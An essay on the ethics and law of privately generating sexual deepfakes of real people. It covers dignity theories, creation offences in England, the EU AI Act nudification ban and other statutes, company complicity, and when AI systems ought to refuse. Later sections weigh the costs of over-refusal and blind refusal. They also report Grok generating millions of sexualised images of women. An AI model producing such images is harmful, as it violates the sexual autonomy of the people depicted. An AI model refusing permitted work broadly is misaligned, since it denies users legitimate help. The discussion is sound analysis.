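The private video of the manager begging or being beaten seems different, because the employee invents what she does in it instead of responding to something she chose. He treats her more like a person of lower rank, whose fear and pain are there to entertain him, than like a thing. Her begging gratifies him only because she is a person with pride who can be humiliated. This still fits the definition of a dignitary wrong, but Nussbaum's list describes it less well, because the list concerns treating people as objects.

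The video also differs from the dartboard in other ways, which are easier to see if we vary them separately.

| What the employee makes | Looks real | Shows her degraded | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph on a dartboard | Yes | No | No |
| A crude cartoon of her begging | No | Yes | No |
| A realistic video of her begging | Yes | Yes | No |
| A realistic, tender love scene with her | Yes | Not obviously | Yes |

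The photograph on the dartboard is an ordinary picture of the manager, and the darts hit only paper. The cartoon shows the manager herself brought low, but most people would probably tolerate it about as readily, so showing someone degraded can't be the whole objection to the video. (This is a guess, since Brigham and colleagues did not ask about such scenes.)

Realism makes a more noticeable difference. If the manager discovered a lifelike video of herself being beaten, she might reasonably fear that he was planning to attack her. Under Öhman's guarantees, she will never discover it, and nobody will mistake it for a recording. Watching it might still make him more willing to hurt her, but that would be a concern about her safety rather than her dignity. It is hard to see why realism alone should make the video a greater insult to her dignity than the cartoon.

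The love scene shows that sexual content and degradation are separate matters. The employee may adore his manager, and the scene need not mock her. Many people would still say he needed her permission, and would say so more readily than about the cartoon. That fits Gardner and Shute's remarks about the social meaning of sex. But someone concerned mainly with degradation should object to the begging video at least as much as to the love scene, even though the video contains no sex.

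### The man who agreed to be thrown

If a dignitary wrong is more than a lack of consent, a person might suffer one even after agreeing to the act. French courts considered this in a case that did not involve images. In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began appearing in "dwarf-tossing" events, where discotheque customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. He took part willingly, wore protective gear and earned a wage. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of the events.

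A lower court overturned the ban, but the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, restored it in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995). It held that the attraction used a disabled person as a projectile and that its very purpose offended human dignity. The safety measures and Wackenheim's voluntary, paid participation did not change that conclusion.

Frydman (1995), the court's independent adviser, had given it fuller reasons in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*. He said spectators came to see a person with dwarfism being thrown, rather than to see how far a weight could travel. The customers, often drunk, lifted Wackenheim by a handle like a suitcase. Frydman argued that dignity is absolute and doesn't depend on each person's opinion of it, so consent was legally irrelevant and payment, if anything, made matters worse. He thought that deciding otherwise would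 treat one man's gain as more important than the humiliation of a whole community.

Wackenheim replied that he had been lonely and unemployed before he took the job, which paid him 20,000 francs a month. Frydman called this argument morally awkward but was not persuaded. Wackenheim then complained to the United Nations, saying that there was no work in France for people like him and that dignity consists in having a job. He lost again in the Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), but the committee decided only his discrimination complaint on its merits, so it did not have to decide whether he or the French state understood his dignity better. It found that the ban had objective grounds, since only people with dwarfism could be thrown, and that it was compatible with the aims of the human rights treaty.

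*“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats Wackenheim's case as an example of a deep tension between human rights that protect dignity and those that protect agency. France overruled his decision about his own working life to defend his dignity, but he experienced this as an affront to his dignity.

Gardner and Shute take a position between Wackenheim's and the court's. They think someone who watches pornography may be using a performer purely for gratification, even if she freely agreed to appear. This is still objectification, and still wrong, but because she consented, the viewer does not violate her right to sexual autonomy. Respecting people includes letting them make such choices, even bad ones.

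Suppose the manager's husband asks whether he may make a private video of her begging, and she happily agrees. On the consent account, the video is unobjectionable. Gardner and Shute could say that he might still be demeaning her, but that her agreement permits it. Most of the reasons for the French ruling don't apply here, because nobody handles her, no crowd enjoys the spectacle, and no group of people sees itself mocked. France told the committee that dwarf-tossing was a public practice and therefore not part of Wackenheim's private life. Frydman thought that pornographic shows, however crude, did not offend human dignity. The case therefore gives little support for overriding a person's agreement to a degrading image that stays private.

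The case also raises the question of who decides what is degrading. Suppose a user, without asking Wackenheim, privately generates a realistic video of customers throwing him. Wackenheim saw nothing degrading in the real events. If his opinion settles the matter, the video doesn't degrade him, and whether an image violates someone's dignity depends on that person's views. If it doesn't, the user may have degraded a man who would happily have posed for the same footage. That would keep dignity separate from consent, but it is hard to see how the complaint could then be Wackenheim's own.

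## Laws on making sexual images without sharing them

In some countries, the user with the holiday photograph commits a crime by making the fake nude, but in others only by showing or sending it to somebody. Most legislators first banned distribution, but several have since added a *creation offence*, the crime of making such a depiction even if nobody else sees it.

*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) compares such laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, whose members may soon vote on whether to make creating these images an offence. The table groups nine of the laws by what they punish.

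| Group | Place and statute | Act covered | Maximum prison term | State of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years | In force since 2025 |
| Transmission | Australia: federal Criminal Code | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the material | In force since 2024 |
| Making | England and Wales: Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66E | Creating | 6 months | In force since 6 February 2026 |
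| Making | Victoria: Crimes Act 1958 | Producing or distributing | 3 years | Enacted in 2022, now in force |
| Making | New South Wales: Crimes Act 1900 | Creating or altering images or audio | 3 years | In force by August 2026 |
| Making | Texas: Penal Code, section 21.165 | Producing or distributing | 1 year | In force since 2023 |
| Making | Florida: Florida Statutes, chapter 836 | Generating or soliciting | 5 years | In force by August 2026 |
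| Making and possession | South Korea: special Act on sexual crimes | Making; also possessing, buying, saving or watching | 7 years for making, 3 for the rest | In force since 2024 |
| Making and possession | Netherlands: Criminal Code (Article 139h in 2023) | Making or possessing | 1 year | In force by 2023 |

These legislators disagree widely about how serious it is to make such images privately. Florida's maximum sentence is ten times England's, and South Korea's maximum for only watching someone else's fake is six times England's maximum for making one. Actual sentences can be much lower than the maximum. When a Dutch court first applied Article 139h to a deepfake in 2023, it gave a man who had both made and distributed the video 180 hours of community service.

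A law against "making" may also cover less than the word suggests. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024) reports that the Texas offence originally applied only to videos made with intent to deceive. B in Öhman's case has nobody to deceive, so B might have been innocent under that version. Texas has since extended its law from "video" to "media". As late as July 2024, McGlynn and Toparlak cited South Korea as a country that punished making only when the maker intended to distribute the result. South Korea now has one of the widest laws.

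### How England came to punish making

England's law changed almost as sharply. In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed making it a crime to take or share an intimate image of somebody without their consent, whatever the motive. The sharing offence would cover deepfakes and "nudified" photographs, but the Commission did not recommend making it a crime to create them. It accepted that creating them could cause harms similar to other image abuse, but concluded from its evidence that most of the harm came when somebody shared the image or threatened to.

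The Commission also decided against punishing possession of intimate images, including real ones. People forget where their files are, and the Commission thought they should not risk a conviction for that. It added that so many people hold such images without consent that the police could not act on every report.

According to *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022), the Law Commission agreed that making a deepfake violates its subject's sexual autonomy, but held that someone who doesn't know about the image suffers little or no harm. It concluded that punishing the maker would therefore interfere too much with freedom of expression. The Commission treated secretly *taking* an intimate photograph differently, because that violates privacy more tangibly even if the victim never learns of it.

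Allen calls this inconsistent, since the Commission also recommended that prosecutors not have to prove harm in any intimate image case. Allen argues that if taking an intimate photograph of someone without consent is wrong in itself, so is making a deepfake.

I think this objection is only partly right. The Commission decided against requiring proof of harm for practical reasons, because harm would be difficult to prove and proving it would put victims through more. A legislature can ban a kind of conduct because it usually does harm, and need not make prosecutors prove harm each time. Edwards defends a ban on all trespass in much the same way. It is harder for the Commission to explain why it should be a crime to take a sexual image of someone who never finds out, but not to make a fake one. Its answer depends on the difference that Koplin and Bhatia draw between exposing a woman's real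 body and inventing one. That difference is real, but it only shows that making a fake isn't a breach of privacy in their narrow sense, and the Commission had already conceded that making a fake violates sexual autonomy.

According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the government first accepted the Commission's recommendations, and the Online Safety Act 2023 created the offences of sharing and threatening to share intimate images. In April 2024, however, ministers also proposed an offence of creating them. It would have applied only to people who made an image for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. McGlynn and Toparlak objected that motives are hard to prove and make no difference to the victim. A maker could say he did it for a laugh, which is how the nudify app ClothOff advertises itself.

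That proposal lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force* records that the House of Lords agreed to an amendment to a data bill in February 2025. A creation offence that applies whatever the motive became law that June in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The government did not bring it into force at once, and critics accused ministers of delay. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images prompted them to act, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

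### What the English offence covers

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person commits the offence if three things are true:

1. They intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of someone else.
2. That person does not consent to its creation.
3. The maker does not reasonably believe that the person consents.

A purported intimate image must look like a photograph or film of the person, or appear to include one, and must appear to show an adult in an intimate state. This excludes drawings, cartoons, erotic stories, and edits that add nothing intimate, such as cropping the holiday photograph to show only the colleague's feet.

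Consent can be general, so fans commit no crime if a performer has invited them to make any fakes of her they like. Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including what the maker did to find out whether the person consented. A user who made a fake nude of a colleague without asking would have trouble meeting this test, and posting beach photographs is hardly consent to a fake nude.

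Requesting such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the person asked is. The offence covers requests to "a particular person or persons", or to people generally. Someone who orders a fake on a message board clearly commits it, but it is less clear whether someone who types a request into a chatbot does. If they don't, a user whose request the AI system refuses may have committed neither offence.

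In both cases, the accused can avoid conviction by proving they had a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors must bring charges within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. The new offences don't cover possession, so someone whose image is discovered four years after they made it could not be prosecuted under them for making or keeping it. A court that convicts someone can take away the image and the phone or laptop that holds it.

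This wording fits the consent account best. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the colleague knew about the picture, that anyone else saw it, or that the user had a sexual motive. The user who digitally undresses her only to test an app is guilty, though he might not have been under the 2024 proposal. B in Öhman's case would also be guilty, even though nobody would ever find out.

The other accounts fit the offence less well. If it protected authority over one's likeness in general, it would apply to the user who puts the colleague's face on the hero of a western. If it protected dignity, it would apply to the realistic video of a manager begging to keep her job, and a degrading sexual video of her might be an offence even if she agreed to it. The Law Commission had already left out some images made by degrading an ordinary photograph, including images of semen on a picture of a clothed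 person. It called them "violating" but reasoned that they reveal the maker's sexuality and do not show the victim in an intimate way.

Someone concerned only about leaks might draft the same offence, because it is hard to disprove a maker's claim that he meant to keep a picture private. The wording therefore doesn't prove that legislators rejected the harm account.

### The European ban on AI systems

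The English creation offence targets the person who makes the image, while the European Union's ban mainly targets the companies that supply the tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the prohibited practices in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

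The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies even if nobody shares the material, unless the person has given consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".

"Realistic" describes how the person looks or sounds. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the real one, so a fake that gives the colleague a tattoo she doesn't have still counts. Images with cartoonish or physically impossible bodies don't count. Pictures that show her partly undressed with her intimate parts covered are also excluded, as are edits that don't make an existing intimate picture more explicit, such as changing its background.

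The English offence and the EU ban therefore cover somewhat different material.

| What a tool makes without the person's consent | English creation offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic fake nude | Covered | Covered |
| A realistic fake in underwear | Usually covered | Not covered if intimate parts stay hidden |
| Realistic sexual audio in the person's voice | Not covered | Covered |
| A cartoon nude | Not covered | Not covered |
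| An erotic story | Not covered | Apparently not covered |
| A realistic video of a clothed manager begging | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the ban, companies may not supply a system whose purpose is to make the prohibited material, such as a nudify app. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from a general-purpose system without significant technical modification, a company may supply it only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

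The regulation's preamble lists examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent users from making the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that they can. So a company hasn't necessarily broken the law if one user finds an ingenious way round a good filter, but it may have if it ignores reports of the method. What counts as a reasonable correction also depends on how the company distributes the system. For example, the developer of an open-weight model can't easily change copies that people have already downloaded.

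A company may still offer a tool for making intimate images of real people who agree. It would need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent, so a user's claim to have permission would presumably not be enough. The consent must also be specific, which is stricter than English law, under which the performer's open invitation to her fans is sufficient.

The trade site ComplexDiscovery (2026) notes that the ban carries "top-tier penalties". Under the AI Act, fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

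The ban also prohibits *using* a system to make the material, but this probably doesn't apply to the user with the holiday photograph. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes an exemption for individuals who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". If the user were in the EU, the company might therefore break the ban by supplying the tool, while the user would not break the AI Act by making the picture. National criminal law may still apply, as it would in the Netherlands. According to Bailie, an EU directive requires every member state to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but lets each country decide whether to criminalise making them privately.

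The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through an unrelated package of amendments when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. It also points out that companies can still export systems they may not sell inside the EU.

Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it a crime in England to make or supply a tool for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times that for a user, which makes sense if one app can produce thousands of pictures. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent.

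### Arguments for creation offences

Most countries punish voyeurism even if the victim never finds out and the voyeur shows nobody the film. McGlynn and Toparlak call making sexual deepfakes "the new voyeurism" and think the law should treat it the same way. The comparison shows that an undiscovered act can reasonably be a crime, but unlike a hidden camera, a deepfake doesn't expose the victim's actual body.

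Their argument from fear is better suited to law than to judging B. In a 2024 survey they cite, 91% of the women who responded thought deepfaking threatened women's safety. A legislature decides on the whole practice, including pictures that leak, so it can properly consider this fear if it is fear of a real danger and not just disgust at what people do in private.

McGlynn and Toparlak also expect a creation offence to change what companies do. If making the images is a crime, a nudify app's makers can't claim it has a lawful purpose, and search engines and payment firms have less excuse for helping it. After the British government announced its 2024 proposal, the largest deepfake pornography site and a nudify app blocked visitors from the UK. This is the pair's most persuasive evidence, because companies changed their behaviour. But determined visitors could disguise their location, and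 a law aimed directly at suppliers might achieve the same result without criminalising users. British ministers evidently wanted both approaches. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) describes a plan to add creating and requesting such images to the offences that online services must prioritise tackling.

There is less evidence that the offence would deter people from making these images. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a survey in which most people who admitted to image-based sexual abuse said that criminal penalties would have been the best deterrent. But the survey dates from 2017, before nudify apps existed, and people are not always good judges of what would have stopped them. Someone who expects never to get caught may also not think about penalties.

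### Arguments against them

Criminologist Lara Karaian, whose defence of sexual fantasy FIPA republished from The Conversation, worries that making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes expands the definition of sex crime, and the prison system, before researchers understand who makes deepfakes and why. For people upset by a deepfake, Karaian would rely on civil claims, such as invasion of privacy, and on orders to take the material down. Criminal law already deals with harassment and extortion.

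These remedies might work against a man who posts a fake, but they do little about one who keeps it to himself. There is nothing to take down, and the woman can't sue over a picture she doesn't know about. McGlynn and Toparlak add that a civil claim requires a maker she can identify who has money to pay. A critic could reply that she doesn't need a remedy for something that hasn't affected her, but that assumes making the image privately is harmless.

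McGlynn and Toparlak, like Danaher, point to the risk that images made for private fantasy will be shared or stolen. They also ask why a man's interest in a particular fantasy should outweigh a woman's interest in her sexual autonomy. A creation offence leaves him free to imagine, write about and draw her. It removes one way of having the fantasy and protects her from the kind of record most likely to damage her.

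Police can't detect a picture that someone makes at home and shows to nobody. McGlynn and Toparlak accept that police will get involved only when a picture comes to light, but say that many offences are hard to enforce and that a law can still express condemnation. This limit should reassure people who fear that officers will go looking for private images, but it also means the law will punish careless makers more often than careful ones. The law may also discourage makers from confessing, since apologising would now mean admitting a crime.

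The Law Commission thought that a creation offence would restrict expression too much. McGlynn and Toparlak regard sexual deepfakes as abuse with little value as expression, and argue that fear of them silences women by driving them out of public life. Allen makes the same point about women who stop posting ordinary photographs. These arguments are a good response to a claim of free expression from a man who wants pornography of his colleague.

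It is less convincing against an artist who makes a realistic nude of a prime minister to mock official portraits. McGlynn and Toparlak would give the artist no special defence, because the politician hasn't consented and almost any maker could claim to be an artist. In England, the artist could try to prove a reasonable excuse, but the Act doesn't list what counts as one. Ministers must review that defence and publish the results within two years of the offence taking effect.

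In the United States, the strongest precedent for not punishing people who make sexual images and keep them private is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found films and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, rejecting Georgia's argument that it could protect people's minds from obscenity. The Court said the state has no business telling a man "sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch.

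*Stanley* protects a private viewer even when the state could ban the sale of what he is watching. But the case concerned possession, and nobody claimed the films depicted a real person who objected. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish private possession of child pornography, partly because Ohio was trying to protect the children in it rather than control the viewer's mind. Texas and Florida could similarly argue that their creation offences protect the woman in the picture. A defendant could answer that a deepfake of an adult records no real event, unlike pornography of a real child, which records a crime against that child, and that a picture nobody else sees does the woman no harm.

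## Why an AI system might refuse, and what refusing costs

*Stanley* barred the state from punishing a man for having films in his home, but it didn't require anyone to make films for him. When an AI system refuses to turn a holiday photo of a user's colleague into a nude image, the company behind it doesn't search the user's home or imprison him. A refusal therefore needs less justification than a criminal conviction, but it needs more than the claim that the user is doing something wrong.

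An AI system that refused to take part in any wrong, however minor, would be useless for much of ordinary life. It couldn't, for example, help someone make up an excuse to get out of a friend's birthday dinner, because lying to a friend is usually a minor wrong. A refusal can also be right even if the person asking does nothing wrong, like the wife whose husband had agreed to the picture.

Even if the user's conduct is wrong, whether the system should refuse also depends on how much the company contributes to the wrong and what happens if its system gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same request.

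### Who makes the picture

Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* reported that during the Grok scandal, one user of the social network X told critics that blaming Grok was "like blaming a pen". X itself warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objects that this response treats the system as a neutral tool and leaves all responsibility with users.

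A generative model differs from a pen in ways that are easier to see beside some other means of making a picture.

| Means | Who supplies the skill | What the supplier can know about this picture | Can the supplier turn it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintbrush | The painter | Nothing | No |
| Photo-editing software | Mostly the user | Usually nothing | Usually not |
| Commissioned artist | The artist | Whatever the client reveals | Yes |
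| Generative model | The system | Whatever the user types or uploads | Yes |

An art shop can't prevent its brushes from being used for an objectionable painting unless it stops selling brushes. But an artist can agree to paint a client's garden and decline to paint the client's colleague naked. Most people would think an artist who accepted the second commission had a part in the result that the shop didn't.

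The model is closer to the artist, except that the artist is a person with a conscience, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be responsible for anything. We can assess the company without settling that question. The company is like the owner of a portrait studio who tells the staff which commissions to accept, and so decides what will happen to the holiday photograph without ever seeing it.

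Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, note that several American states punish "creating" these images without making clear who counts as a creator. It could be the user, the company that runs the app, or the developer of the underlying model.

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, offer a more precise vocabulary. *Complicity*, as they define it, is a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, where the contribution does or could help to cause the wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a *co-principal* who bears full responsibility. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their measure of a helper's blame as a formula:

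blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows how they interact. The paint shop knows nothing about the painting, so its R is zero and it bears no blame. A general-purpose AI company may sincerely want nobody to make fake nudes of colleagues with its product, which makes S zero, but the first half of the formula can still be large. A nudify service has a high S as well, and might even be a co-principal, since making such images is the purpose of its product.

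C depends partly on how central the contribution is and how close it is to the wrong in the causal chain. The AI system's contribution is both central and close, because the system generates the whole picture. It is less clear whether the contribution is *essential*, since the user might have gone to another service. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a back-up assassin, who would matter only if the first one missed. The existence of other services reduces the company's contribution only on this dimension.

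We can't use the formula to determine whether private generation is wrong. If it wrongs nobody and creates no serious risk, B is zero and there is nothing to be complicit in. The company's role also depends on which account of the wrong we accept. For Kirkpatrick and Madung, the violation is the processing of someone's likeness, which happens on the company's computers, so on their view the company looks more like a co-principal. On the harm account, the damage comes later, when somebody finds the picture or the user shares it, so the company is less directly involved.

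A company that couldn't have known what a particular user would do may have an excuse after the fact. But *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review of a book on the subject, points out that people who are still deciding whether to help want to know whether helping would be *justified*. A company writing rules for its system is still deciding, and it can now predict these requests very well, even if it can't predict who will send them.

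### One answer for a thousand users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people upload a photograph of someone and ask for a nude version. Fifty have that person's permission, 700 don't but plan to keep the picture private, and 250 plan to show it to others. They all type much the same words, so the system has to comply with all the requests or refuse them all.

If refusing stops 40% of the 950 people without permission from getting the picture anywhere, it prevents 380 pictures and turns away 50 people who had permission. Refusing is then the better rule on the consent account, unless turning away one of those 50 is more than 7.6 times as bad as making one picture without consent. If refusing stops only 4%, it prevents 38 pictures, and the threshold falls to 0.76 times.

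A harm theorist would count the 380 pictures differently. The people who wanted 280 of them meant to keep them private, so those pictures matter only because they might get out, and these people's disappointment counts against refusing. But the other 100 were meant to be shown to others, and a harm theorist could reasonably think that preventing those is worth disappointing everyone else. So someone who is sure that B in Öhman's case does nothing wrong can still want an AI system to refuse B, because B's request looks just like the others.

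Refusing is fair to B because it doesn't accuse B of anything, just as pharmacists who won't sell strong painkillers without a prescription don't accuse their customers of being addicts. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Fisher and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should have a justification for declining a task, and that people should have a way to override the refusal, with the security risks and who becomes liable carefully tracked. For a nude picture of a real person, the natural override is proof that the person agreed.

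### What it would take to check consent

In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Georgetown University computer scientist Elissa Redmiles says the company has to recognise who is in the picture and then find out whether that person agreed to it.

Face recognition is an obvious tool for the first part, but researchers have barely tested it on generated images, whose pixels follow different statistical patterns from those of photographs. Airport staff use it to check whether a traveller is exactly the person on the list, whereas the colleague cares whether people who know her would recognise her, which can happen even with a cartoon. A model that has learned a celebrity's face too well can also produce a lookalike for a user who named nobody.

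Checking one willing person is easier than searching for everybody. A husband could let the system compare his face on camera with the uploaded photograph, then approve the particular picture his wife wants. That would help some of the 50 users in the example. It would also leave the company with a scan of his face attached to a sexual request, and after the leaks at Secret Desires and MyLovely.AI, a couple might sensibly prefer to be refused. The company could delete the scan at once, but then it would have little evidence if he later denied agreeing. The camera also wouldn't show whether someone behind it was telling him to say yes.

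The alternative is a register of people who do *not* want sexual images of themselves. Redmiles mentions that Civitai, a site where people share image models, claimed to let people opt into this kind of protection. A register can protect only those who know about it and are willing to provide images of their faces, so the colleague would have to submit to a biometric search to prevent something she may never have imagined. Platforms that host real intimate images often believe the person who reports one, but people can report only images they have found, so this doesn't help with a picture on somebody else's laptop.

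A story may have no face to compare, and thousands of people can share a name. Until somebody solves these problems, a company has to either trust the user's word or refuse some people who are telling the truth.

### The case against refusing

Those people lose a way to express their sexual imagination, which is an important part of many lives. AI systems offer this to people who can't draw or write well, including people whose neighbours would punish their desires. Redmiles's team interviewed 28 members of communities that make sexual content with AI, and only three described making non-consensual images. Moderators told the team that people came to these communities because they had found few other places for uncensored sexual expression. A company that responds to the colleague's complaint by banning all sexual content also penalises people like the other 25. Redmiles adds that sweeping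 bans tend to push people to the parts of the internet that are hardest to govern.

AI systems should refuse less. A rule against sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented still lets users generate images of invented people, and they can still imagine a colleague. The rule works well for requests to sexualize a colleague's holiday photograph, but less well when extended to writing. A woman who wants help with a memoir about a man who raped her is asking for sexual text about a real person without his consent, and refusing her would protect him at her expense. Even if stories can wrong the people they depict, people write them for such varied reasons that a rule made for fake nudes won't fit.

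Satire raises a similar difficulty because it often degrades people on purpose. A comedian drafting a sketch in which a prime minister grovels to a donor needs the minister to look ridiculous, and a rule against degrading depictions would block the draft. A company can avoid most of this problem by refusing only realistic sexual images. An artist who wants a photorealistic nude of the minister would still be refused, and the option of painting one instead only partly answers that objection.

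Another complaint is that refusing is paternalistic. This is fair if the company refuses because making the picture would coarsen the user or deepen an obsession, since he is an adult. It doesn't apply if the company refuses in order to protect the colleague. But if a performer asked for a degrading picture of herself, proved who she was, and was refused for the sake of her own dignity, she could fairly make the same complaint as Wackenheim.

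To refuse some requests, a system has to examine all of them, and people who don't want police reading private notebooks may not want software reading their fantasies either. This worry is partly misplaced, because a system has to process a request to carry it out anyway, and it can refuse without keeping a record or telling anyone. Keeping records is worth opposing, because a company that stores refused requests for staff to review is building the sort of archive that leaks. But detecting repeated attempts requires keeping some information, so a company that deletes everything can't fully enforce its rules.

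The largest drawback of refusing may be that it blocks innocent requests by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of a million image requests are for sexual fakes of real people. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 950 fakes and 9,990 innocent requests. About 91% of the blocked requests are for something else, perhaps a diagram for a breast-cancer leaflet or a copy of a Renaissance nude. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, warn of a related risk of over-censoring, because tools that detect whether a sexual image is synthetic can't distinguish abuse from artistic nudity that someone made of themselves with AI, where the difference is consent.

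Language models can also refuse to help users get round rules that are unjust or absurd, which is the subject of *Blind Refusal* (2026). Philosophy of Computing's newsletter introducing the paper, also titled *Blind Refusal*, argues that this matters more as people get more of their information through AI, particularly if politics becomes more authoritarian. Similarly, if a government made it illegal to mock its leader, a system that had learned to refuse "degrading depictions of real people" would enforce the ban without being asked to.

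Several of these objections rest on the power of a few unelected companies, whose systems more than a billion people use. Thoughtful people disagree about whether making these depictions privately is wrong, and telling users to go elsewhere is a weak reply if the big companies all adopt the same rule. But a company that complies also takes a side, because it acts as if the person depicted has no claim worth respecting, and that person can't protest by leaving the service as a user can. Since a company can't be neutral, the fairest thing it can do is publish a narrow rule that applies only where a particular person could object.

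### Whether refusing changes anything

Much of this would not matter if every refused user could get the same picture elsewhere within minutes. Open-weight models can't be recalled, and nudify sites advertise openly. Recent research is relevant here, but nearly all of it counts pictures that people share or request in public.

The case that company choices matter starts with image models. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 on its own servers, with filtered training data and checks on requests and results. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people used it at scale for sexual fakes. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion four months later with weak safeguards, and then filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2. On Civitai, searches for three explicit terms gave these results:

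| Model | Adult images in training data | Search hits | Add-on models tagged as explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Present | At least 179,345 | 37,075 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 128 | 186 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Apparently present again | At least 300,000 | 19,015 |

The differences are very large, but they cover all explicit content, most of which may not depict real people. They also reflect which model people preferred. Users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, so the filtering may have moved the activity without reducing it. If every developer had filtered from the start, users would have had no unfiltered model to return to.

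Grok provides better evidence about ordinary users. After Elon Musk posted a Grok image of an undressed woman on a rocket in late December 2025, weekly image requests rose from about 311,000 to 4.4 million, as Qiwei and colleagues recount. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. These users could have gone to nudify sites for years before this surge, so most of them probably would not have made the same pictures without Grok.

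The restrictions also had an effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of sampled images from Grok's account on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around the turn of the year to under 10% by 13–14 January. Grok's own website and app could still make more explicit pictures. X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers after 9 January. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, verified users had accounted for only 22% of generations before that, so the change could have cut the volume by up to 78% if nobody subscribed to keep generating images.

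The main evidence on the other side comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025). On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The researchers estimated how many weekly posts deepfake forums on three other sites would have had without these events. They used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of forums for other kinds of pornography that had closely tracked the deepfake forums until then. After the events, the deepfake forums had more weekly posts than estimated.

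| Forum | Extra posts per week |
|---|---|
| Unnamed site A, fakes | 737 |
| Unnamed site B, AI-generated | 103 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86.1% were requests for fakes of real people.

So closing a big site didn't end the activity. But the closure and the law may not have caused the increase. AI tools were improving that year, which would increase posts about deepfakes but have little effect on posts about other pornography, so comparing these forums with others can't rule out that the growth would have happened anyway. On site A, the growth began in March, before either event. The closure is also weak evidence about what happens when a generator refuses, because MrDeepfakes was a place to share pictures and learn techniques, and the generators kept running after it closed.

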